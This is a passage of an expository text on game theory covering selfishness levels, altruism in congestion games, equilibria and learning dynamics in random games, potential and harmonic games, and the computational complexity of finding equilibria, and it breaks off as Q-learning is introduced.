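Apt and Schäfer extend the Prisoner's Dilemma to n players by letting each one pay a cost c to give every other player a benefit b, where b is greater than c. The selfishness level is

c / (b(n − 1) − c)

A player who stops cooperating saves c, while the others lose b(n − 1) in total. Adding players increases that loss but not the saving, so the level of shared interest needed to sustain cooperation falls.

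In their public goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a common fund. The fund multiplies the contributions by m and divides the result equally among all n players, whether or not they contributed. If m is between 1 and n, the level is

(1 − m/n) / (m − 1)

In a public goods game where contributions are multiplied by m and split equally among n players, the weight a player must place on others' payoffs to be willing to contribute rises with n. A contribution of 1 always adds m − 1 to the total payoff, but the contributor gets back only m/n, so players in larger groups have more reason to free-ride. The required weight falls as m rises. Economists have observed both effects in experiments.

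Apt and Schäfer conclude that the n-player Prisoner's Dilemma becomes less acute as the group grows, but this depends on their choice of measure. In a large group, giving each player even a small share of social welfare makes them care a lot about others, because social welfare includes so many people's payoffs. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead has each player keep a share s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest s at which cooperating is still in each player's interest. With two players, s is 1 − λ.

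In the n-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator that keeps a share s of its own reward bears sc of the cost and receives (1 − s)b from the others. It therefore does not lose by cooperating as long as s is at most b/(b + c), regardless of the size of the group. In the public goods game, the limit on s is only m/n. The table uses b = 2, c = 1 and m = 2.

| Players | Prisoner's Dilemma: selfishness level | Prisoner's Dilemma: share kept | Public goods: selfishness level | Public goods: share kept |
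|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 2/3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 2/3 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

On this measure, the Prisoner's Dilemma is equally hard for any number of players, while a hundred people contributing to a public good would have to give away 98 per cent of what they earn. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) likewise finds that similar-looking dilemmas can require very different amounts of sharing, and that some large groups would have to share almost all their rewards.

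Willis and colleagues also estimated the level in games too complex to solve on paper, using AI agents that learn by trial and error. In one of these games, up to seven agents harvest apples that grow back more slowly when fewer are left. Groups of two to four learned to leave enough apples, but groups of five to seven stripped the trees, since each agent bore a smaller share of the future loss. The researchers then made the selfishly trained agents exchange increasing shares of their rewards. In one seven-agent harvesting game, the average total reward was 208 when each agent kept 46 per cent of its own reward, 295 at 33 per cent and 540 at 29 per cent. Keeping less than 29 per cent brought no further improvement. These figures come from one learning method, so they are estimates of where the equilibria change.

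### Games with an infinite level

Matching pennies has an infinite selfishness level. Its social welfare is always 0, so adding a share of it to each player's payoff changes nothing, and the game still has no pure equilibrium. If we allow mixed equilibria, the level is 0, because every outcome is a social optimum.

Apt and Schäfer also find an infinite level in a model of the tragedy of the commons. Each player takes a fraction xᵢ of a shared resource, and its payoff is xᵢ(1 − total taken), or 0 if the total exceeds 1. Social welfare is highest, at 1/4, when the players together take half the resource. If two players take 1/4 each and one then takes 0.01 more, that player gains 0.0024 and social welfare falls by 0.0001, so the appeal factor is 24. For an extra 0.001, it is 249. The factor grows without limit as the extra amount shrinks, so no α is large enough to make every such increase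 unprofitable.

The problem is less severe than the infinite level suggests, because moderate concern for others removes most of the welfare loss, although only complete agreement would remove all of it. Without altruism, there is an equilibrium in which each player takes 1/3, and social welfare is 89 per cent of its maximum. At α = 1, which is λ = 1/3, each takes 2/7, and social welfare is 98 per cent of its maximum.

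The other two examples are the Cournot and Bertrand models of competing firms. Firms choose how much to produce in the Cournot model and what price to charge in the Bertrand model. In the Bertrand model, a firm that slightly undercuts the price that maximizes joint profit takes the whole market from its rival, while joint profit barely changes. Social welfare here counts only the firms' profits, so the "social optimum" is a cartel, and customers may be better off without it.

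The Traveler's Dilemma would come close to Bertrand's game if the travellers could change their claims in smaller steps. With steps of 0.01, a traveller who undercut 100 by one step would gain 1.99 and reduce the total payoff by only 0.02, so the selfishness level would be 99.5 instead of 1/2.

### The best and the worst equilibrium

The selfishness level requires only that one equilibrium be optimal. Other equilibria may remain, and some may be very bad. In the Traveler's Dilemma, (100, 100) becomes an equilibrium when λ reaches 1/4, but so does every other pair of equal claims, and (2, 2) remains an equilibrium until λ passes 1/2. A traveller who raises their claim from 2 loses 2 and gives the other traveller 2 more, which isn't worthwhile for anyone who cares more about their own payoff than the other's.

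Caring about the other player doesn't eliminate the worse equilibrium of the stag hunt either. Both hunters going after hare is an equilibrium at every λ below 1, since a hunter who switches to stag alone gives up a hare without helping the other. Concern does make hunting stag less risky. Stag is the better choice when the probability that the other hunter goes after stag is above ¾(1 − λ), a threshold that falls from 3/4 for selfish hunters to 1/2 at λ = 1/3.

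Computer scientists use two ratios to compare equilibria with the social optimum. The price of anarchy is the highest possible social welfare divided by social welfare in the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. When outcomes are measured as costs, the ratios are inverted, so a ratio of 1 always means that the equilibrium is socially optimal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with selfish players, both ratios are 6/2 = 3. In the Traveler's Dilemma, both are 50 for selfish travellers, but when λ is between 1/4 and 1/2, the price of stability falls to 1 while the price of anarchy stays at 50.

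Both ratios are common in the study of congestion games, in which players choose roads or other resources that slow down as more people use them. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, give an example that works as follows. Three drivers each choose between a short route and a long one, using highways A, B and C and lanes a, b and c:

| | Short route | Long route |
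|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1** | A, a | B, C, b |
| **Driver 2** | B, b | C, A, c |
| **Driver 3** | C, c | A, B, a |

Suppose each driver's delay on a road equals the number of drivers using it. If all take short routes, nobody shares a road, so each driver's delay is 2 and the total is 6. If all take long routes, two drivers share each highway, so each driver's delay is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 and the total is 15. If only one driver then switches to the short route, that driver joins two others on a highway and one on a lane, and the delay is still 3 + 2 = 5. Both arrangements are therefore equilibria. The price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 15/6 = 2.5, the highest possible for selfish players when delays grow linearly with traffic.

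### How altruism can make the worst equilibrium worse

Altruism among drivers can make the worst equilibrium worse. Suppose each driver minimises (1 − a) × own delay + a × total delay, so that a = 0 is selfish and a = 1 means caring only about the total. Chen and colleagues show that the price of anarchy for linear congestion games is (5 + 4a)/(2 + a), which rises from 2.5 for selfish drivers to 3 for fully altruistic ones.

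To see why, let the highways be slower, with a delay of 2 for every driver on them. The delays are now:

| Drivers on short routes | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 27 |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 21 |
| All | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

A selfish driver 1 leaves the long route because switching cuts its own delay from 9 to 8. Driver 2 then gains by switching, and so does driver 3, so the only pure equilibrium for selfish drivers is the best arrangement. A fully altruistic driver 1 has no reason to switch first, because the total delay would stay at 27. Three altruists can therefore stay on the long routes, with three times the delay they could have had.

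The result does not depend on the tie. With any highway delay between 1 and 2, a selfish driver gains by leaving first and so starts the improvement, while an altruist stays because leaving would increase the total. The altruist correctly predicts the effect of its own move, but it takes the other drivers' routes as given, as every best response does, and the improvement comes only after the others have moved too.

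The same mechanism can do more damage when players share costs. Suppose ten people share a facility that costs 20, paying 2 each, although another would serve them all for 1. A selfish person would leave and pay 1. Someone with a = 1/2 gives equal weight to their own payment and the group's total, so staying counts as (2 + 20)/2 = 11. Leaving counts as (1 + 21)/2 = 11, because the other nine still have to pay for the expensive facility, so nobody gains by leaving. With n players, the price of anarchy in these games is n/(1 − a). For ten players, that is 10 if they are selfish and 20 if a = 1/2, and it grows without limit as a approaches 1.

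These are worst cases over all games of a given type and all their equilibria. The best equilibrium tends to improve with altruism. Chen and colleagues prove that the price of stability in linear congestion games is at most 2/(1 + a), which falls to 1 for full altruists. So as altruism increases, the guarantee for the best equilibrium improves while the guarantee for the worst one deteriorates. Which guarantee matters more depends on how the players reach equilibrium.

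Equilibria can be even worse when players care more about others than about themselves. Bilò (2013), in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, reports the price of anarchy when each player puts weight λ on the sum of the others' costs and 1 − λ on its own. It reaches 3 at λ = 1/2, as in the example. For larger λ it is (2 − λ)/(1 − λ), which is 11 at λ = 0.9 and grows without limit as λ approaches 1.

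The price of anarchy does fall with altruism if every player chooses a single resource from the same list, such as one of several machines, and delays are linear. For pure equilibria it is 4/(3 + a), which falls from 4/3 to 1 as the level of altruism, a, rises from 0 to 1. Moving a player from a crowded machine to a quieter one can reduce total delay, which gives an altruist a reason to move. But altruism does not eliminate inefficient mixed equilibria. If two players each toss a coin to choose between two identical machines, they choose the same machine half the time, and this is an equilibrium however altruistic they are.

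### Altruists among selfish drivers

The drivers so far were all equally altruistic. When only some are altruistic, the selfish ones can cancel out the altruists' sacrifices. This happens even in models where each driver has a negligible effect on traffic, even though an entirely altruistic population always reaches the lowest total delay in those models.

*Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) gives an example with two units of traffic and three parallel roads. In its simplest version, the first road always takes 2 units of time, the second takes a time equal to the amount of traffic on it, and the third always takes 1. Half the drivers can't use the third road. If everyone is selfish, these drivers take the second road and the rest take the third. Every trip takes 1, so the total delay is 2.

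Suppose the drivers who can't use the third road become altruistic. An altruist on the second road counts its own delay of 1 plus another 1 for slowing down the others, so the first road, with a delay of 2, is just as good. If the altruists move there, the selfish drivers can fill the second road and bring its delay back to 1. Each altruist is then delayed by 2, nobody else is any faster, and the total delay has risen to 3. If the first road's delay were 1.9 instead, the altruists would strictly prefer it, and the total would still rise, to 2.9.

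Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, proves that adding altruists to selfish traffic can multiply the total delay by up to 1.5, but no more, when delays are linear and the network is built by joining roads end to end or side by side. The greatest harm occurs when exactly half the traffic is altruistic. By comparison, entirely selfish traffic has a total delay of at most 4/3 times the optimum.

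Hill and Brown identify two conditions that together guarantee that converting more selfish drivers into altruists never increases the total delay on such networks. Every driver must have access to the same routes, and those must include every route that the roads physically allow. The three-road example breaks the first condition. Another example breaks the second by forbidding one combination of roads, and the total delay rises from 4 to 5 when half the drivers become altruistic.

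## Payoff correlation and best-response dynamics in random games

The games discussed so far illustrate particular points but don't show what is typical. To find out how common a property is, theorists fill payoff tables with random numbers and work out how often the resulting games have it.

*Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2019) borrows this approach from ecology. Robert May modeled ecosystems with random interactions between predators and prey and found that larger ones tend to be less stable. Since many large ecosystems have lasted a long time, they must differ from random ones, and ecologists are still working out how. Random games likewise serve as a baseline for real situations.

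### How many pure equilibria to expect

Suppose two players have K actions each, and every payoff is an independent random number. An outcome is a pure equilibrium if the row player's payoff is the highest in its column and the column player's is the highest in its row. Each condition holds with probability 1/K, so both hold with probability 1/K². There are K² outcomes, so the expected number of pure equilibria is exactly 1 for any K.

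In large games, the number of pure equilibria follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, as counts of rare, nearly independent events usually do. About 37 per cent of games have no pure equilibrium, 37 per cent have one, and 26 per cent have more.

In *On the number of pure strategy Nash equilibria in random games*, Rinott and Scarsini (2000) let the players' payoffs in the same outcome be correlated but keep different outcomes independent. As the number of players or actions grows, the number of pure equilibria goes to zero if the correlation is negative and grows without limit if it is positive. It approaches a Poisson distribution only when the players' payoffs are independent.

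An outcome is a pure-strategy equilibrium only if each player's payoff is the best that player can get given the other's action. Positive correlation between the players' payoffs makes it more likely that both conditions hold at the same outcome, and negative correlation makes it less likely. In a zero-sum game with ten actions each, the row player's equilibrium payoff must be the highest of the ten in its column and the lowest of the ten in its row. Only about one random zero-sum game of this size in 9,200 has such an outcome.

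*Best-response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini, 2022) uses a model that is easier to calculate with. Player A's payoffs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. For each outcome separately, player B's payoff is a copy of A's with probability p, and otherwise a new random number. At p = 0 all payoffs are independent, and at p = 1 the game is common-payoff. In a large table, the correlation between the players' payoffs, with all outcomes weighted equally, is close to p.

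Let A have K actions and B have L. If an outcome's payoff is copied, it is an equilibrium when that one number beats A's K − 1 alternatives and B's L − 1 alternatives. It must be the highest of K + L − 1 independent numbers, which has probability 1/(K + L − 1). If the payoff isn't copied, two separate numbers must each be the highest in their own group, which has probability 1/KL. Multiplying by the number of outcomes, KL, gives

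expected number of pure equilibria = p × KL/(K + L − 1) + (1 − p)

| Actions per player | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.03 | 1.17 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 5.9 | 25.6 | 50.3 |

Payoff correlation barely changes the expected number of pure Nash equilibria when each player has two actions, but when each has 100, a correlation of only p = 0.1 multiplies it by about six. When each player has a large number of actions K, the actual number of equilibria is nearly always close to pK/2.

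### Runs that settle and runs that cycle

An equilibrium may exist without the players finding it. In best-response dynamics, players take turns switching to a best response to the others' current strategies. Here they use only pure strategies, so with two players the process either stops at a pure equilibrium or cycles forever.

Pangallo and colleagues give an example with four actions per player in which both can happen. The table shows only the best responses, with a 1 for each player's best response to the other's action and a 0 everywhere else.

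| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | **1**, 0 | 0, **1** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 0, **1** | **1**, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **c** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | **1**, **1** | **1**, 0 |
| **d** | 0, **1** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The row player starts at c and the column player at b. If the column player moves first, it switches to c, its best response to the row player's c. The row player's best response to c is also c, so the run stops after one move at the only pure equilibrium.

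If the row player moves first from the same place, its best response to b is b. The column player then switches to a, the row player to a, the column player to b, and the row player back to b. The players now cycle forever through the four cells in the top left corner, which are matching pennies with payoffs in different units. Either player can move first and can face any of four actions, so there are eight ways to start, and five of them lead to this cycle.

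Mimun and colleagues prove that, as the number of actions grows, the probability that a run reaches an equilibrium goes to 1 for any fixed p above 0. At p = 0 it goes to 0, even though 63 per cent of large games with independent payoffs have a pure equilibrium.

To see why runs fail there, suppose each player has 100 actions. When a player faces an action for the first time, the player's best response is equally likely to be any of the 100. If the best response is the action the player is already using, the run has reached an equilibrium. If it is an action the player used earlier, the run has entered a cycle. The chance of reaching an equilibrium is 1 in 100 on every move, but the chance of entering a cycle rises as the players use more actions. About 83 per cent of runs therefore end in a cycle. With 10,000 actions each, about 98 per cent do.

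Copied payoffs make a run more likely to stop before it cycles. A player who has just moved has picked its highest available payoff, so if the other player shares that payoff, the other player is less likely to find a better one. The shared payoff rises with each move in a streak of copied outcomes. After s such outcomes in a large game, the next player can improve with probability at most 3/(s + 3). For any fixed p, a long enough streak eventually occurs, and in a large enough game it occurs before the run has had time to cycle. A smaller p requires a larger game. In large common-payoff games, a run from a random starting point takes 1.7 moves on average.

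With more than two players, the order of moves also matters. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2023) compares players who move in a fixed rotation with players who move in random order. In large games with independent payoffs, a fixed rotation almost never reaches a pure equilibrium, while a random order almost always does if there is one. A random order can break up a cycle that depends on who moves next.

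### Potential and harmonic games

In some games, best responding can never cycle. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied these in 1996 and called them potential games. A game is a potential game if we can give every outcome a number, its potential, so that whenever one player switches action, that player's payoff and the potential change by the same amount.

Each time a player switches to a better action, the potential rises, so a run can never return to an outcome it has left. Since there are finitely many outcomes, the run must eventually stop at one where nobody can gain by switching, which is a pure equilibrium.

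Common-payoff games are potential games, with the shared payoff as the potential. The congestion games of the previous section are also potential games, so selfish drivers who reroute one at a time always reach an equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma is one too, although its payoff correlation is −0.69. Its potential is 0 if both players cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both do. When players best-respond from mutual cooperation, the potential rises to 3 while social welfare falls from 6 to 2, so reaching an equilibrium does not imply that the players are doing well.

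A zero-sum game can have a potential. Suppose each of two players can take 1 from the other. Taking always raises a player's own payoff by 1, so the number of players who take is a potential, and both end up taking. Matching pennies is also zero-sum but has no potential. Its best responses cycle through all four cells, and each move raises the payoff of the player who switches by 2, so a potential would have to be 8 higher when play returned to the first cell.

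*Flows and Decompositions of Games* introduced harmonic games as the counterpart of potential games. In the simplest version, the players' possible gains from switching cancel out at every outcome a:

sum over players i and actions b of [uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)] = 0

In every cell of matching pennies, for example, one player would gain 2 by switching and the other would lose 2. A more general definition puts positive weights on the actions. At a pure equilibrium no player can gain by switching, so the gains and losses could cancel only if every player were indifferent among all its actions. Apart from such trivial cases, harmonic games therefore have no pure equilibria, and best-response dynamics never settle.

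Every game is the sum of a potential game and a harmonic game, and the split is unique apart from changes that don't affect the equilibria. Suppose two players each show a penny. The row player gets 3 and the column player 1 if the pennies match, and they get −3 and −1 if the pennies differ. In the potential part of this game, both players get 2 for a match and −2 otherwise. The harmonic part is matching pennies, in which the row player gets 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, and the column player gets the opposite. The potential part is larger, so both players want to match, and neither changes their choice once they do. If the potential payoffs shrink from 2 to 0.5, the column player gets −0.5 for a match and 0.5 otherwise, so best responses cycle as they do in matching pennies.

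This split has the same weakness as the split into shared and zero-sum parts, because both depend on the units of the payoffs. In the first version of the pennies game, dividing the row player's payoffs by 3 produces a common-payoff game with no harmonic part. The original harmonic part came from a difference in scale, since the two players had no conflict of interest.

Some learning methods that adjust more gradually than best responding also fail to converge in harmonic games. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studies players who shift their mixed strategies towards whatever would have had the highest payoff so far, with a penalty that stops them from committing to one action too quickly. If the players adjust continuously, their strategies repeatedly return arbitrarily close to the starting point, so they never settle. If they adjust in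 separate steps, they may end up in a permanent best-response cycle.

A small change in the method fixes this. If the players also extrapolate, for instance by assuming that the latest payoffs will recur in the next round, they converge to a Nash equilibrium from any starting point. In *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest*, Zhou, Dong and Wang (2025) extend this result to all two-player zero-sum games and bound how long it takes. The players need at most a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε² to reach a round in which no player could gain more than ε by switching, so halving ε quadruples the bound. They still converge if they deviate from the method, provided the deviations add up to a finite total. Whether the players cycle therefore depends on how they learn as well as on the game.

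### Cycles and chaos in learning

Galla and Farmer (2013), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, tested a learning rule that economists had fitted to experiments with people. Each player keeps a score for every action and updates it after each round:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + the action's expected payoff against the other's current strategy

The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × score). A high α means the player forgets quickly, and a high β means it responds strongly to differences in score. Galla and Farmer drew games with 50 actions per player and varied the correlation between the two players' payoffs.

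| Payoff correlation | Short memory | Long memory |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | One stable point | Cycles or chaos |
| Positive | One stable point | Many stable points |

A stable point is a pair of strategies at which learning stops. In chaos, the strategies never settle or repeat, and tiny differences in starting strategies grow until long-range prediction is impossible. An action may be almost unused for a long time, with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷², and then suddenly become common. Play was most irregular at a payoff correlation of about −0.6, and Galla and Farmer did not know why. They conjectured that some games are unlearnable by any method, because even a careful observer could not collect enough data to predict the other player's next action.

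The short-memory column is less reassuring than it looks, because a stable point of this rule need not be a Nash equilibrium. Forgetting pulls each player towards using all its actions equally, so players who forget almost everything and respond weakly will settle close to an even mixture in any game, whether or not that mixture is a good strategy.

More players make settling harder. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, applied the same rule to n players. When payoffs are uncorrelated and the number of actions is very large, they calculated that play reaches a single stable point only if

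α/β > √(e(n − 1))

where e ≈ 2.72 and β is adjusted for the size of the game. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16 for a hundred, so larger groups have to forget faster or respond more weakly. In two-player zero-sum games, any forgetting at all is enough for play to settle. With three or more players, zero-sum games can be chaotic even when players forget.

Players in these larger games also can't all be strongly opposed to each other. If n players' payoffs always add up to zero and the game treats the players alike, the correlation between any two players' payoffs is −1/(n − 1), or about −0.11 for ten players. A small negative correlation between each pair can therefore be as much conflict as the game allows.

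The results for many players rest mostly on theory. A game with ten players and ten actions each has a hundred billion payoffs, so Sanders and colleagues could simulate only small cases, such as five players with four actions each. There the calculated boundary roughly followed the simulated one but was consistently too high. For two players with 50 actions each, the two boundaries matched well.

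These findings all concern one learning rule. Pangallo and colleagues asked whether best-response cycles could predict the behaviour of six learning rules. These included fictitious play, in which a player best-responds to the average of the other's past actions, and a rule in which a player tries to anticipate the other's next move. For each game, they divided the number of actions in best-response cycles by the number in either cycles or pure equilibria. The four-action example above scores 2/3, because each player has two actions in the cycle and one in the equilibrium.

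They ran each rule from 100 starting points in each of 1,000 random games with 20 actions per player and uncorrelated payoffs. When they grouped the games by their best-response cycles and equilibria, this score explained at least 78 per cent of the variation in how often learning failed to settle. That is a strong result, because none of the six rules follows the best-response path exactly. But the prediction is still rough. In games with one pure equilibrium and no best-response cycles, learning typically failed about 35 per cent of the time, partly because players can also cycle through actions that improve their payoffs but aren't best responses.

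As expected, learning settled less often when payoff correlation was lower or players had more actions. It almost always settled with positive correlation, but at a correlation of −0.7 it failed to settle about 70 per cent of the time with four actions per player and nearly always with eight or more. Fictitious play was the exception, often reaching a mixed equilibrium in large competitive games where the other rules failed.

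This seems to contradict Galla and Farmer, who found that play could settle under strong negative correlation. The difference is in the players' memory. Pangallo and colleagues chose settings that let players get close to a Nash equilibrium, which requires a fairly long memory and a strong response. Galla and Farmer also found chaos under those conditions.

### From random tables to real situations

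All these models draw each outcome's payoffs independently of the other outcomes' payoffs. Real payoffs are rarely like that. If a firm raises its price by a penny, its profit usually changes little, and in the Traveler's Dilemma the payoffs from claiming 57 and 58 are close.

In the same game, each traveller has 99 possible claims, and the payoff correlation is about 0.985. In the copying model, a game of that size with p = 0.985 would have about 49 pure equilibria, and best responding would typically stop within a few moves. The actual game has one pure equilibrium, and best responding from claims of 100 each takes 99 moves to reach it. Nearly every move leaves the travellers with less in total. Best responding does settle, as the model predicts for positive correlation, but the model is wrong about where it settles and how fast.

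A game's structure can also prevent the cycles that the random model predicts. Pangallo and colleagues found that only 2.7 per cent of random games with ten actions per player and a payoff correlation of −0.7 have no best-response cycles. Potential games never have them, whatever the correlation, and designers of auctions and internet routing can choose rules that produce such games. Games that are only close to being potential games may still have cycles, especially when players have many actions. When Pangallo and colleagues moved random games 80 per cent of the way towards being potential games, the average cycle score was 0.05 with three actions per player and 0.35 with fifty.

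Mimun and colleagues think the real challenge for the field is to find a general way of assigning probabilities to games. Until someone does, "almost all games" means almost all games under a particular way of drawing them. Such results are most useful for situations with many actions and no known structure, and Galla and Farmer give financial markets as an example. But the experiments that support Galla and Farmer's learning rule mostly involved games with few actions.

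People do sometimes cycle. In *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, Frey and Goldstone (2013) had groups play a game similar to rock-paper-scissors that rewards thinking exactly one step ahead of the others. The groups' choices went round in stable cycles, with players reasoning about two steps ahead, although economists had argued that this kind of reasoning would help players settle at an equilibrium.

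The benefit of positive payoff correlation for convergence depends on players taking turns and seeing each other's moves. Suppose the two drivers without traffic rules start on different sides of the road. If only one switches, they are safe. If both best-respond at the same time, they swap sides and are still in conflict, and this can repeat forever even though their interests agree completely.

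Players who choose only once face a similar problem, and more equilibria make it worse. In a random game without ties, two pure equilibria never share a row or a column, so players who aim for different ones end up at neither. With ten actions each and p = 1, there are about five equilibria. If each player picks one of five at random, they choose the same one only a fifth of the time. If both players know the payoff table, they can solve this at p = 1 by aiming for the equilibrium with the highest payoff. When p is below 1, they may disagree about which equilibrium is best.

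## Computing and learning under each assumption

A player who knows the payoff table can find its best-case value by reading through the table, and its worst-case value by solving a routine optimisation problem. Nobody knows a fast way to find a Nash equilibrium in every game, and players who learn by trial and error face the same difficulty.

### Three computations

Finding the best-case value means looking through Kⁿ numbers if there are n players with K actions each.

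The worst-case value is the solution to a linear programme, a problem in which one maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Player 1 chooses a probability p(a) for each of its actions and a guarantee v:

maximise v, subject to Σ p(a)u₁(a, b) ≥ v for every b

Here b is a combination of actions by all the other players, so the programme treats them as one opponent. In Harsanyi's two-player game, if the row player chooses x with probability p, the constraints are 3p + (1 − p) ≥ v and 2(1 − p) ≥ v. The highest v that satisfies both is 3/2, at p = 1/4. Computers can solve linear programmes in polynomial time, so the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the table.

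Treating the opponents as one player doesn't change the worst-case value, but it can change the minmax value, as it did in the three-player coin game. Christian Borgs and colleagues proved in 2008 that computing the minmax value against opponents who randomise independently is NP-hard with three players, so a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

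In a two-player game, the hard part of finding a Nash equilibrium is working out which actions each player uses. Once we guess those, the conditions that make each player indifferent among them are linear and easy to solve. But a player with ten actions has 1,023 possible sets of actions to use, so two such players have about a million pairs of sets. With 50 actions each, there are about 10³⁰ pairs. With three or more players, the equations multiply different players' probabilities together, so they are generally not linear even when the guess is right.

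Correlated equilibrium avoids both problems. The unknowns are the probabilities of whole outcomes, and every condition is linear in them, so a linear programme can find a correlated equilibrium, or even the one with the highest social welfare. For the two drivers on a collision course, the equilibrium with the highest welfare has both lights red at once half the time, and each driver averages 5.25.

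### What PPAD-completeness means

Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD in 1994 as a class of problems that always have a solution, but the proof that one exists gives no quick way to find it.

The standard example is a puzzle about a huge number of rooms joined by one-way corridors. Each room has at most one way in and one way out, and a short computer program tells you which rooms come before and after any room. You start in a room with a way out but no way in. If you keep walking, you will reach a dead end, because there are finitely many rooms and returning to an earlier one would require an extra way in. The task is to find a dead end or another room with no way in. If a room's number is 100 binary digits long, there may be 10³⁰ rooms to walk through, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every such program.

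PPAD is the class of problems that can be translated into this puzzle. Finding a Nash equilibrium is one of them, because the fixed-point theorem behind it can be proved by following a chain of this kind. "Complete" means that any such puzzle can also be turned into a game whose equilibria give the answer. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed this for games with several players, and Chen and Deng showed in 2006 that two players are enough. A fast method for all two-player games would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

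The computer scientist Kamal Jain said of markets, "If your laptop cannot find it, neither can the market." The same reasoning applies to AI agents. If some population of agents always reached a Nash equilibrium quickly in every game, simulating those agents would find one quickly too. So if PPAD problems are as hard as they seem, equilibrium can't be a reliable prediction for every game.

Nash equilibrium may still be a good prediction for a particular game, because PPAD-completeness concerns the hardest cases. Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer (2026), in *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium*, excluded fully random games from their main tests because such games often have equilibria that use only a few actions. They also tried five types of game from a standard library, with up to six players and six actions each. Only one type consistently needed more than a search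 through pure strategies, and that search took less than two seconds. The hardness result applies to finding strategies that are all best responses to each other, not to computing one player's best response.

### Approximate equilibria and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Players might settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount ε by switching. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed in 2003 that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every two-player game with K actions per player has an approximate equilibrium in which each player mixes evenly over a list of about (log K)/ε² actions, with repeats allowed. Trying every list takes about K^((log K)/ε²) steps. For a fixed ε, this is "quasi-polynomial", which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential.

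Researchers then asked whether anything faster was possible, and some of their answers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. ETH held that this takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some positive c. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that brings the exponent down to about n log log n/√(log n), and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation. The effect on equilibrium problems depends on what each hardness result assumed:

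| Problem, for two players | Assumption behind the hardness result | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find an exact equilibrium | PPAD has no polynomial-time method | Unaffected |
| Decide whether an exact equilibrium reaches a given social welfare | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| Find an approximate equilibrium, for a small fixed ε | The room puzzle takes nearly exponential time | Still stands |
| Find an approximate equilibrium with nearly the best social welfare | ETH | Assumption false |

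The last result, by Braverman, Ko and Weinstein (2015), is that this problem needs quasi-polynomial time under ETH. Their conclusion may still be true, since a false hypothesis can have true consequences, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The proof already loses logarithmic factors, so it should still work, with a slightly weaker bound, if 3-SAT takes 2^(n/(log n)^c) steps for some constant c. The new algorithm doesn't rule that out. Hazan and Krauthgamer (2011) had also given evidence that the problem is hard, based on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random network instead of on ETH.

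The third result, by Aviad Rubinstein (2016), rests on "ETH for PPAD", an assumption that is separate from ETH but not independent of it. Checking whether a room is a dead end takes only a few runs of the program, so one can write the puzzle as a 3-SAT problem of similar size and apply the new algorithm. This does not refute Rubinstein's assumption, which is stated only up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, because the algorithm saves less than one such factor. It does refute a stricter version in which the exponent is fully proportional to the program's size.

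The refutation has no practical effect on solving games. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm only does exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

### Q-learning with friends, foes and equilibria

The same three assumptions appear in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards as they move between situations, called states. In a stochastic game, the players' joint action in each state determines their rewards and the next state. Q-learning keeps an estimate Qᵢ(s, a) of the total reward player i can expect after joint action a in state s. After each step, the player moves this estimate towards the reward it has just received plus the value of the new state s′:

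Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − η)Qᵢ(s, a) + η[rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′)]

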